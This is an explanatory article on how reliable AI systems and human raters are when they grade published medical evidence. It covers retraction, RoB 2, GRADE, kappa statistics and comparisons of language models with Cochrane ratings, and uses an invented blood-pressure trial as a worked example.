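# AI systems as judges of published science: reliability, appeal and the concentration of authority

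## What does it mean to let an AI system judge published science?

Researchers, journals and health agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess published scientific papers. Some systems rate how well medical trials were conducted. Others estimate whether a result would appear again in a new experiment, or search papers for arithmetic errors, manipulated images and signs of fraud. Less visibly, search and question-answering tools select which studies a reader sees and how much space each one gets. Many of the newer systems use large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs are trained on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and follow written instructions.

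An assessment of this kind becomes an adjudication when other people are expected to act on it, such as an editor deciding whether to retract a paper, a panel writing a treatment guideline or a doctor choosing a drug. People have long made such judgements themselves, under rules about who decides what.

### How a finding gains and loses standing

In an invented case, researchers at a hospital called Larkfield test a new blood-pressure drug, pelorine. They run a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether each patient receives the drug or a placebo, so that apart from luck the groups differ only in their treatment. Each group has 112 patients. After three months, blood pressure is 10 mmHg lower on pelorine than on placebo.

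The team sends its manuscript to a journal, whose editor passes it to outside experts for peer review. The experts criticise the paper and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection, but the editor decides. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of the rules for medical journals written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows an editor to depart from the reviewers' recommendations or to decide without consulting reviewers. ICMJE also expects journals to state clearly how authors can appeal.

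A single trial is rarely enough to settle medical practice. It usually takes a systematic review, in which a team gathers every study that meets criteria set in advance. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, practitioners and patient advocates, publishes many of these reviews, and the World Health Organization has based guidelines on dozens of them. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) write in the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook that a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published.

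Where the studies are similar enough, the team combines their numbers in a meta-analysis. Most methods, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (2026), take a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, with Wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Yᵢ is the effect in trial i, Wᵢ is its weight and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. Larger trials have smaller standard errors and so get more weight. Suppose two small trials of pelorine found reductions of 2 and 0 mmHg, each with a standard error of 4, while Larkfield had a standard error of 2. The weights are 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25. The pooled reduction is 7 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 3.8 to 10.2.

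The review team must then say how far to trust that figure. Often using a Cochrane tool called RoB 2, it rates each trial's risk of bias, which is the likelihood that flaws in design or conduct have distorted the result. It also uses a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A guideline panel then uses the evidence to decide whether to recommend the drug.

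Editors also decide whether to take away a paper's standing. The journal publishes a correction for an error of fact. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* excludes disputes over method from corrections, since those belong in letters or new papers. If an honest mistake changes the main result but the underlying science appears valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

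An expression of concern warns readers about a paper while the facts are still unclear. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an editor should publish one when concerns are substantial and credible but the information does not yet allow the editor to decide whether to correct or retract the paper. The paper may later be corrected, retracted or left unchanged, or the concern may remain unresolved.

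A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe its purpose as correcting the literature, not punishing the authors. They leave the final decision to the editor, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher can investigate and make recommendations. The paper remains available, and ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* requires the journal to label it as retracted in every form.

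Retraction notices come late and often do not reach the people who use the finding. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials. The retractions came a median of 21.3 months after publication. Journals initiated 85% of them and the trials' authors 9%. Of 847 systematic reviews that had pooled such trials, 38% were published after one of those trials had been retracted. Removing the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a figure of only 5% for reviews that corrected their text after a retraction. A paper's influence can therefore be very different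 from what its official status would suggest, and an AI system can affect either.

### What an AI system can do to a finding

A **flag** is a notice that a paper may contain an error or signs of fraud, before anyone has confirmed it. Suppose a program checks Larkfield's table of side effects, which reports dizziness in 14.0% of the 112 patients on pelorine. Fifteen patients would be 13.4% and sixteen would be 14.3%, so no whole number of patients fits. Five patients may have skipped the question, since 15 out of 107 is 14.0%, but a typing error or invented data would also explain the figure. The authors now have to find their records, and if the flag is public, some colleagues will read it as an accusation. Doctors have no reason yet to change what they prescribe, but Mo and colleagues warn that wrongly flagging a sound trial can delay legitimate evidence, use up reviewers' time and damage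 reputations.

**Grading** places a trial, or all the evidence on a question, on a scale that others use. An AI system might rate Larkfield at high risk of bias because the paper does not report whether staff knew which patients received the drug. The certainty of the evidence on pelorine then drops from moderate to low. The paper itself does not change, and its authors may never hear of the rating. But the guideline panel may make a conditional recommendation instead of a strong one, and some patients who would have received the drug will not. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* makes the same point about blood thinners, that doctors are likely to act differently depending on whether they find the evidence convincing.

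**Bring about a retraction.** Only a journal can retract a paper, but an AI system's output can start the process or, if the editor relies on it entirely, decide the outcome. Suppose the editor asks for Larkfield's patient records, the authors cannot produce them, and the journal retracts the paper. The authors then have a retraction on their public record. Anyone redoing the meta-analysis has only the two small trials, and the pooled reduction falls from 7 mmHg to 1, with an interval from −4.5 to 6.5 that includes zero. Doctors lose their main reason to prescribe pelorine, which helps patients if the data were false but harms them if the records were merely lost and the drug works.

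Real retractions have had effects of this size. Xu and colleagues describe a review of anti-sickness drugs that pooled 19 trials and put the risk of nausea on droperidol at 1.36 times the risk on granisetron. When the retracted trials were removed, three remained and the ratio fell to 0.94. The interval, 0.67 to 1.33, was compatible with either drug being better.

**Reweighting** changes how much a finding counts in a summary, a ranking or an answer, without changing the paper's formal status. A doctor asks an AI assistant whether pelorine works. If the assistant pools the three trials but gives Larkfield half its usual weight, the estimated effect is 5.5 mmHg instead of 7. If it leaves Larkfield out, the estimate is 1, the same as after a retraction. There is no editorial decision or notice for the authors to appeal. Patients may get different treatment because their doctors use different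 software. Human reviewers weight studies too, but in a meta-analysis they state their formula, and anyone with the data can rerun it.

### Advice, default and final decision

How much any of these acts matters depends on what a person still has to do before the output takes effect. When the system only gives advice, a reviewer reads the AI's rating of Larkfield, reads the paper, and enters their own rating. The judgement is delegated only when the output stands unless someone intervenes. In the milder form of delegation, the AI's rating goes into the review by default, and a reviewer can overrule it. In the strongest form, the output is final, as when a search tool discards every paper below some score and nobody looks at the discards.

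In practice, a default differs from advice because it takes effect even when nobody reads it. An editor who receives three hundred AI assessments a week and has time to check only ten is working with a default, even if the journal's policy calls the system advisory.

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have drawn up a comparable scale. The RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) of March 2026 sorts uses of AI by task and type of tool. According to Cochrane (2026), outputs in the category "acceptable for use" may go directly into a review if its authors account for limitations and possible biases. The other categories are use that requires human verification and inappropriate use (Knowledgespeak, 2026). Cochrane and three partner organisations had already issued a joint statement in November 2025, which New York Medical College's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*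 summarises. They hold authors responsible for their decision to use AI and require human oversight. For fraud screening, Mo and colleagues similarly want AI to decide which trials people examine first, but not which trials are sound.

### How to score a judge

Tests of systems that flag papers usually report sensitivity, the share of faulty papers that the system flags, and specificity, the share of sound papers that it leaves alone. An editor who wants to know how likely a flagged paper is to be faulty needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged papers that are faulty.

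A system's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common the problem is. Imagine 1,000 papers, of which 50 contain a serious error, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty papers, but also 95 of the 950 sound ones, so its positive predictive value is only 32% (45 of 140). If half of the papers were faulty, the same system would reach 90%. A tool that does well on a test set full of errors can therefore produce mostly false alarms in an ordinary journal.

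For grades, tests more often report agreement between the AI and a human rater. Raw agreement flatters both of them, because two raters who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an AI system and an expert each sort the same 100 trials into 70 at low risk of bias and 30 at high risk, and they agree on 80 trials. By chance alone, they would agree on a proportion of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes κ as the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is "removed from consideration". Here, κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

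Researchers often call κ values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, acknowledges that these labels are arbitrary. κ also depends on the mix of cases. If both raters had rated 90 of the 100 trials as low risk and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and κ would be −0.11.

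### What counts as the right answer

All these statistics compare the AI's output with a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome that the tester treats as correct. The meaning of a good score depends largely on which standard the tester chooses.

The most common way to grade an AI system is against human consensus: two or more experts rate the same trial and resolve their differences, and the tester compares the AI's rating with theirs. This is often the only option, since no instrument measures risk of bias directly. But the score measures agreement with the experts, even where they are mistaken. Suppose Larkfield's data are invented and its methods section is faultless. Two experts read the paper and rate it at low risk of bias. An AI system that makes the same mistake gets a perfect score, while one that correctly suspects the data is marked down. This is a realistic worry,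 since an audit cited by Mo and colleagues found false data in 44% of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. The journal's editors had examined patient-level data, which raters who see only the published paper do not have. A high κ may justify using an AI system in place of a second human rater, but it does not establish that either is right about the trial.

Testing a system on planted or confirmed errors gives a firmer answer. The tester inserts mistakes into sound papers, or collects papers whose mistakes the authors or the journal have acknowledged, and counts how many the system finds. The sample may not resemble real papers, however. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and confirmed errors are ones that somebody has already found. The list of known errors may also be incomplete, in which case the tester counts a genuine error that nobody knew about as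 a false alarm.

For claims about the world, the tester can wait for a later replication, which tests the same claim on new data. The largest recent source is SCORE, a programme that evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences between 2019 and 2026. The Center for Open Science reports that about half of the claims tested on new data replicated, meaning that the result was statistically significant and had the original pattern. The median effect shrank by more than half. Replication does not depend on what experts think of a paper, but it is fallible. A true effect can fail to appear in a small or unlucky second study, and a badly conducted study can still reach a true conclusion.

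SCORE also tested whether repeating the original analysis on the original data gave the published result (reproducibility), and whether other reasonable analyses of the same data gave it too (robustness). These two measures and replicability were only modestly correlated with one another. An AI system that predicts replications well may therefore be poor at predicting whether a paper's results can be reproduced from its own data.

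## How reliable is evidence grading when people do it?

People grade medical evidence using written procedures, chiefly RoB 2 for the results of trials and GRADE for whole bodies of evidence. Both leave a good deal to the rater's judgment. Trained raters often disagree about the same studies, although they agree more when they decide beforehand how to handle unclear cases.

### Rating a trial with RoB 2

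*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is designed for rating one result at a time, not a whole trial. In the invented Larkfield trial of pelorine, raters would assess the fall in blood pressure separately from the dizziness, because a machine measures blood pressure but patients report their own dizziness.

The rater works through five domains, which Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) set out in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*:

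1. **Randomisation.** Was the order of treatments random, and did the researchers hide it from the staff who enrolled patients? In some trials, staff have held translucent envelopes up to the light to see which treatment came next.
2. **Deviations from the intended treatment.** Did patients or carers know who was getting what, and did this change the care that patients received?
3. **Missing outcome data.** Did patients drop out for reasons connected with how they were doing?
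4. **Measurement of the outcome.** Could knowing the treatment have influenced whoever recorded the result?
5. **Selection of the reported result.** Did the researchers choose this figure from several measures or analyses after seeing the data?

Each domain has a set of signalling questions, which are meant to be fairly factual. The rater answers each one "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating for the domain: low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk. The rater can override the proposal but should give a reason.

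The overall rating is normally the same as the worst domain's rating. A result is rated low risk only if all five domains are, and high risk if any domain is. Raters may also choose "high" when several domains raise some concerns that together substantially lower their confidence in the result.

Raters have to use judgement well before the final rating. Suppose the Larkfield paper does not report whether staff knew which patients received pelorine. One rater reasons that staff in a placebo-controlled trial probably did not know, and answers "probably no". Another answers "no information". The algorithm may then propose different ratings. Higgins and colleagues allow raters to fill some gaps from context. For example, if a large trial by an experienced clinical trials unit does not describe how it concealed the treatment order, "probably yes" may still be a reasonable answer. Each rater decides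 how much benefit of the doubt a research team deserves.

Missing data are also hard to judge. Higgins and colleagues reject any fixed threshold, including the rule many reviewers use that a loss of under 5% of patients is small and over 20% is large. They imagine a treatment group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have no recorded outcome. Of the other 900, 18 (2%) died. If 20 of the missing 100 also died, the true death rate was 3.8%, nearly double the reported one. Raters can rarely know what happened to the missing patients, so they have to guess from the reasons for dropping out, if the paper gives them.

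### Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

GRADE produces a separate rating for each outcome, such as deaths or side effects, across all the studies that measured it. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a body of randomised trials starts at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning their treatment, start at low. (With a newer tool for assessing such studies, they can start at high, but raters should then generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation.)

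Raters then consider five reasons for lowering the rating:

- risk of bias in the individual studies;
- inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, when there is too little data to pin down the effect;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

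A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Raters can also raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if every plausible bias would work against the effect that the studies found. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of bicycle helmets. In observational studies, the odds of a head injury were about 69% lower among cyclists who wore helmets, an effect large enough to raise the evidence from low to moderate.

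The result is one of GRADE's four levels. According to training slides from Cochrane (2021), "low" means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably is.

RoB 2 ratings inform the first of the five reasons but don't determine the size of the reduction. According to Schünemann and colleagues, "some concerns" can justify no reduction or a reduction of one level, and "high risk" can justify a reduction of one or two levels.

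### From high to low in one review

Antibiotics often cause diarrhoea. Schünemann and colleagues use as an example a review of whether probiotics prevent it in children. For children over five, the review included four trials with 624 participants. Diarrhoea affected 11.2% of children without probiotics and an estimated 9% with them. The risk ratio was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.21, so the data were compatible with anything from nearly halving the risk to raising it by about a fifth.

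| Step | What the reviewers found | Rating after this step | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trials | High | Hardly at all |
| Risk of bias | Many children lost to follow-up | Moderate | How much the losses matter, and whether they cost one level or two |
| Inconsistency | No reduction | Moderate | How much variation between trials is too much |
| Indirectness | No reduction | Moderate | Whether these children and products are close enough to the question |
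| Imprecision | Few cases of diarrhoea and a wide interval | Low | How large a benefit or harm would matter to families |
| Publication bias | No reduction | Low | Whether unfavourable trials are likely to be missing |

The reduction for imprecision is easy to defend. If the groups were of equal size, there were only about 60 cases of diarrhoea, far short of the 400 events that Schünemann and colleagues mention as a rule of thumb. The reduction for risk of bias is more debatable. A rater who thought the losses harmless would have graded the evidence moderate, and one who thought them very serious would have graded it very low.

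The rating also changes the wording readers see. The review reports that probiotics "may" decrease diarrhoea in these children and "probably" decrease it in children under five, for whom the evidence was stronger and rated moderate.

### How far trained raters agree

The best-known test of RoB 2 found little agreement between raters. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently assess the main outcome of 70 randomly chosen trials. Agreement on the overall rating, measured with Fleiss's κ (a version of κ for more than two raters), was 0.16, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.24. Agreement was highest on randomisation, at 0.45. When the raters were judging the effect of being assigned to a treatment, agreement on deviations from the intended treatment was 0.04, barely better than chance. Each assessment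 took 28 minutes on average. The raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews but struggled with the terminology, the wording of the questions and the medical subjects of the trials.

Agreement improves when a team writes its own rules. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, studied four raters working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their κ was −0.15, worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for answering the tool's signalling questions in that review. With the instructions, κ reached 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven. The practice round and the writing took about 40 hours, but the time per trial then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The size of the improvement is uncertain because eleven trials is a small sample.

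A shared rulebook can make a team's ratings more consistent without bringing them closer to other teams' ratings. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave three experienced reviewers a week of training as part of a test of an AI system. The reviewers reached a κ of 0.57 on the overall rating for trials assessed for the effect of assignment. Their agreed ratings still differed from those published by Cochrane review teams for the same trials. For measurement of the outcome, the Cochrane teams rated 32 of 40 trials as low risk, while the three reviewers rated 20 as low risk.

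Huang and colleagues traced much of the gap to two policies. Some Cochrane teams assumed that experienced investigators had concealed the treatment order properly even when the paper did not describe it. Some teams also thought it acceptable for patients who knew their treatment to report their own symptoms when the official assessors did not know it, but the three reviewers disagreed. The reviewers had also read only the main text of each paper, without protocols or appendices, so some of the disagreement came from having less information.

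Teams also disagreed before RoB 2. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared Cochrane teams' ratings of physical therapy trials under the original tool with those of outside reviewers who had not seen the Cochrane ratings. The overall κ was 0.02. Cochrane teams rated 66 trials at high risk of bias, while the outside reviewers rated 31 at high risk. Most of the difference came from trials that the outside reviewers rated "unclear", a category that RoB 2 has since replaced with "some concerns".

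*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical κ for trained reviewers using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20. That range fits raters who work from the general guidance alone, but it is too low for a team that has agreed on its own instructions. Both levels of agreement matter when interpreting studies of AI raters, because a machine that agrees poorly with one team's ratings may agree with them no less than another team would.

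People may rate trials less carefully in published reviews than in these experiments. Minozzi (2022) found that many reviews used RoB 2 to rate whole trials instead of individual results, contrary to the guidance. If a trial measured both blood pressure and dizziness, a reader of such a review cannot tell which result a poor rating applies to.

The figures for GRADE are better, but they vary more. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked 10 research-methods students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. It did not improve further when pairs discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, and Mustafa and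 colleagues concluded that two individual raters are enough. However, all the participants had done training exercises, and more than half belonged to the group that developed GRADE.

Reviewers in an ordinary project agreed less. In *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, two people independently graded 51 outcomes for one review, and their agreement on the overall rating was κ = 0.44. They agreed closely on whether the trials were consistent (0.84) but hardly at all on whether the results were precise enough (0.18). One considered the evidence direct for every outcome, while the other did so for only 41% of them.

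Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, tested a more structured approach, in which a statistical model calculates the GRADE rating from a researcher's answers to a checklist. Agreement between two researchers who used it on 28 meta-analyses was 0.79 on weighted κ, which counts near misses as partial agreement. But when one researcher used the checklist on 15 other meta-analyses and an experienced member of the GRADE Working Group rated them in the usual way, κ was only 0.11. After adjustments to the model it was 0.35, with a very wide interval.

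Where the two raters still differed, the expert had usually ignored flaws too small to justify lowering the grade on their own, while the model had added them up. They also disagreed about which differences between trials would matter to patients, and the expert sometimes relied on knowledge of the field. High agreement between users of a checklist may therefore mean only that they followed the same choices built into it.

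### Whether the grades predict anything

Raters could agree perfectly on meaningless grades, so one way to check the grades is to see whether trials with worse ratings give different results from trials with better ones. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the first well-known study of this kind, in which Schulz and colleagues (1995) compared 250 trials within 33 meta-analyses. They found that trials with inadequate concealment of the treatment order exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with well-concealed ones.

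Later evidence on blinding is less clear. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, examined 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. Their estimates were imprecise, so blinding may still matter, especially for subjective outcomes. But the result weakens the case for routinely marking down unblinded trials.

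Llewellyn and colleagues describe a high GRADE rating as indicating that future research will probably confirm the result, so the natural test of GRADE is whether highly rated estimates hold up. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They started from Cochrane reviews whose evidence had reached high quality, and prepared 160 documents that presented evidence on the same questions at different levels of quality. Pairs of professional reviewers graded each document, using the version of GRADE that US government-funded review centres follow. The team then checked whether each estimate agreed with the one from the high-quality evidence.

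The grades predicted stability poorly. High-grade estimates were less stable, and low-grade estimates more stable, than respondents to an international survey had expected. The concordance index, the chance that a stable estimate has a better grade than an unstable one, was between 0.56 and 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The study included only questions that eventually attracted high-quality evidence. Early estimates may be unusually stable for such questions, so the study cannot show how often low-certainty findings fail in general. Its results are still evidence against treating a "high" grade as a forecast with a known success rate.

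In *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, Howick and colleagues (2020) examined 151 updated Cochrane reviews with GRADE ratings. They found no consistent change in quality in either direction, and only about one updated review in ten had high-quality evidence for its first-listed main outcome. More trials can make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct for weak methods if they repeat the faults of earlier trials.

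### Red meat in 2019

In October 2019 a panel of 14 people, convened by NutriRECS, advised adults to go on eating red and processed meat at their current levels. Its guideline, *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* by Johnston and colleagues, appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The panel used GRADE and rated the evidence of harm as low or very low in certainty. Its recommendation was weak, and three members voted instead for a weak recommendation to eat less.

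Other graders had reached very different conclusions from much of the same research. In 2018 the World Cancer Research Fund had rated the evidence that processed meat causes bowel cancer as "convincing" and the evidence for red meat as "probable". Prominent nutrition researchers, including several at Harvard, asked the journal to hold back the new papers.

The critics' main complaint was that GRADE normally gives cohort studies, which follow people who choose their own food, a starting grade of low. Research on diet and chronic disease depends on these studies because nobody can realistically assign thousands of people to eat more or less meat for decades. The critics argued that GRADE, which was designed largely for evaluating treatments, undervalues consistent results from large cohorts. They favoured scales made for nutrition, such as NutriGrade, which rate such studies more highly.

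The panel's defenders replied that the evidence deserved its low rating. People who eat a lot of meat also differ in smoking, exercise and income, and adjusting for these differences may not remove their influence. Participants also misremember what they eat. The associations were far too small to justify raising the rating. The largest relevant trial, of a low-fat diet in nearly 49,000 women, found little or no effect on deaths, though the women reduced their meat consumption only modestly.

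Both positions are coherent. The critics are right that a fixed starting level makes it very hard for some true claims to reach high certainty. That is a reason to accept that people must sometimes act on low-certainty evidence, but it does not make the evidence more certain. The panel's advice also depended on the weight it gave to how attached people are to eating meat. A panel that cared more about small reductions in cancer could have accepted every GRADE rating and still recommended eating less meat.

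### Disagreement in the open

Defenders of GRADE can accept much of this record. Schünemann and colleagues describe a rating as a judgement made within "a transparent structure", and require review authors to justify every reduction. The GRADE Working Group, whose method more than 120 organisations use or endorse, says that explicit judgements can prevent errors and help others criticise a rating. On this view, two panels may reach different grades even if both used the method properly. A reader of the probiotics review who thinks the missing children unimportant can find that downgrade in the footnotes, reverse it and rate the evidence as moderate.

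This is a good defence of GRADE when the reasons are specific and somebody reads them. It is weaker when a busy doctor sees only the word "low", or when the footnote gives only "serious risk of bias". It is also weaker for RoB 2, because Sterne and colleagues revised the original tool partly to make its ratings more reliable. Minozzi's four raters had a κ of 0.16 when they used the revised tool without further instructions, so for them it largely failed in that aim.

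## How well do AI systems grade evidence?

In most tests of AI grading, researchers take trials that a systematic review has already rated, give a language model the papers and instructions for the rating tool, and compare its ratings with the published ones. On RoB 2, models from 2024 and early 2025 usually agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. Two later results are far better. GPT-5 agreed closely with one Cochrane team, and the developers of the otto-SR system report agreement of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Better models may explain part of the gap, but the testers also used different statistics and reference standards.

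### Agreement with published ratings

Between March and May 2025, Nyrhi and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. They gave 200 trials to four models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek v3. Cochrane teams had rated 100 of the trials with the original Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, and the models' agreement with those ratings (κ) ranged from 0.27 for Gemini to 0.39 for DeepSeek. The other 100 came with RoB 2 ratings from meta-analyses in leading medical journals. For these, κ ranged from 0.06 for o3 to 0.13 for Gemini, and every model's confidence interval included zero.

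The models tended to rate more trials as "some concerns" or "high" on RoB 2 than the published reviews did. Only 38% of the trials that o3 rated high risk had the same rating in the published reviews. Gemini used the "high" rating so rarely that it found just 5% of the trials the reviews had rated high risk.

Missing protocols were one problem, because RoB 2's fifth domain, selection of the reported result, is hard to judge without them. The models failed to retrieve public protocols even when they correctly identified the trial's registration number. Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating for that domain wherever a protocol was missing, but overall agreement stayed low, at 0.05 for o3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek. The models were evidently stricter than the reviewers in other domains too.

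Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, compared o3's ratings with two sets of human ratings. They took 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis, and had a panel of three reviewers rate them without seeing the original ratings. In April and May 2025 they gave the same trials to o3. It rated 34% of them at high risk of bias, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. The panel agreed with five of o3's 17 high ratings. In one extreme case, a 2020 trial by Kim, o3 rated four of the five domains high, while the panel and the original reviewers rated all five low.

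Models can also be too lenient. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in February 2025 on 75 trials that Cochrane teams had rated with the original risk-of-bias tool. GPT-4o gave the same overall rating in 50.7% of cases (κ = 0.22). Of the 53 trials that Cochrane teams had rated high risk, GPT-4o rated 12 low risk. It saw only the methods section of each paper, so it may have missed problems that appear elsewhere, such as many patients dropping out.

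Earlier results were similar. In February 2024, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, compared Claude 2 with Cochrane teams on 100 trials and found 41% agreement on the overall RoB 2 rating (κ = 0.22). They suspected that some of the Cochrane reviews were in the model's training data, so they left the tool's name out of the prompt and gave full instructions for using it, to keep the model from recalling the published ratings. The newer Claude 3 Opus did not do substantially better. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of the field, lists three more RoB 2 tests, with κ values of 0.16 for GPT-4 on 157 trials, 0.24 for GPT-4o on 100 trials, and 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns.

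Speed was the strongest argument for using such models at this stage. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 minutes for a person. Its overall ratings matched Cochrane's for 57.5% of trials assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and for 70% of those assessed for the effect of adhering to it. But Cochrane had rated all 20 trials in the second group at high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored 100%.

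### Newer models

GPT-5 produced the best result for a general-purpose model. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 97 trials from a single Cochrane review of programmes to prevent mental disorders. The model matched the Cochrane team's overall rating 91% of the time, with a κ of 0.78.

GPT-5 may not score as well elsewhere. All the trials came from one review, so it had to match only one team's policies. The review appeared in 2023, and its ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data. In one domain, measurement of the outcome, κ was only 0.31. GPT-3.5, a much older model, also came close to GPT-5 in most domains and fell far behind only on the overall rating, at 0.42, so some of the high agreement may come from this particular set of trials.

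Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trial reports supported the answers. For each answer, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. It found support for 64% of its own answers. The true share may be higher, because support rose when the program retrieved more passages. Even so, a reviewer checking a rating would often not have found the evidence for it in the retrieved passages.

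*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) appears to cover the newest models with published RoB 2 scores. On 201 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human rating for a domain 68% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61% and GPT 5.1 55%. All three developers have since released stronger models.

| Test | Model | Trials and tool | Agreement with published ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
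| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 (February 2024) | 100, RoB 2 | 41%, κ 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 40, RoB 2 | 57.5% (assignment), 70% (adherence) |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o (February 2025) | 75, original tool | 51%, κ 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models (March to May 2025) | 100, original tool | κ 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four | 100, RoB 2 | κ 0.06 to 0.13 |
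| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 (April to May 2025) | 50, RoB 2 | 36%, κ 0.14 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 (published September 2026) | 97 from one review, RoB 2 | 91%, κ 0.78 |
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro (published September 2026) | 201, RoB 2 | 55% to 68%, single domains only |

Some of these κ values give partial credit for near misses and others do not, so small differences between rows mean little.

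Reviewers already use AI systems to rate risk of bias, without waiting for better evidence that the ratings are reliable. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used GPT-5.2, two Claude models and Microsoft Copilot for the first round of RoB 2 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 then merged these into a single set for people to review. The paper lists as a limitation that it did not measure how far the four systems agreed.

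### Rating the same paper twice

Testers can check a model's consistency without a human standard by having it rate the same paper twice. If the two ratings differ, at least one of them does not follow from the paper.

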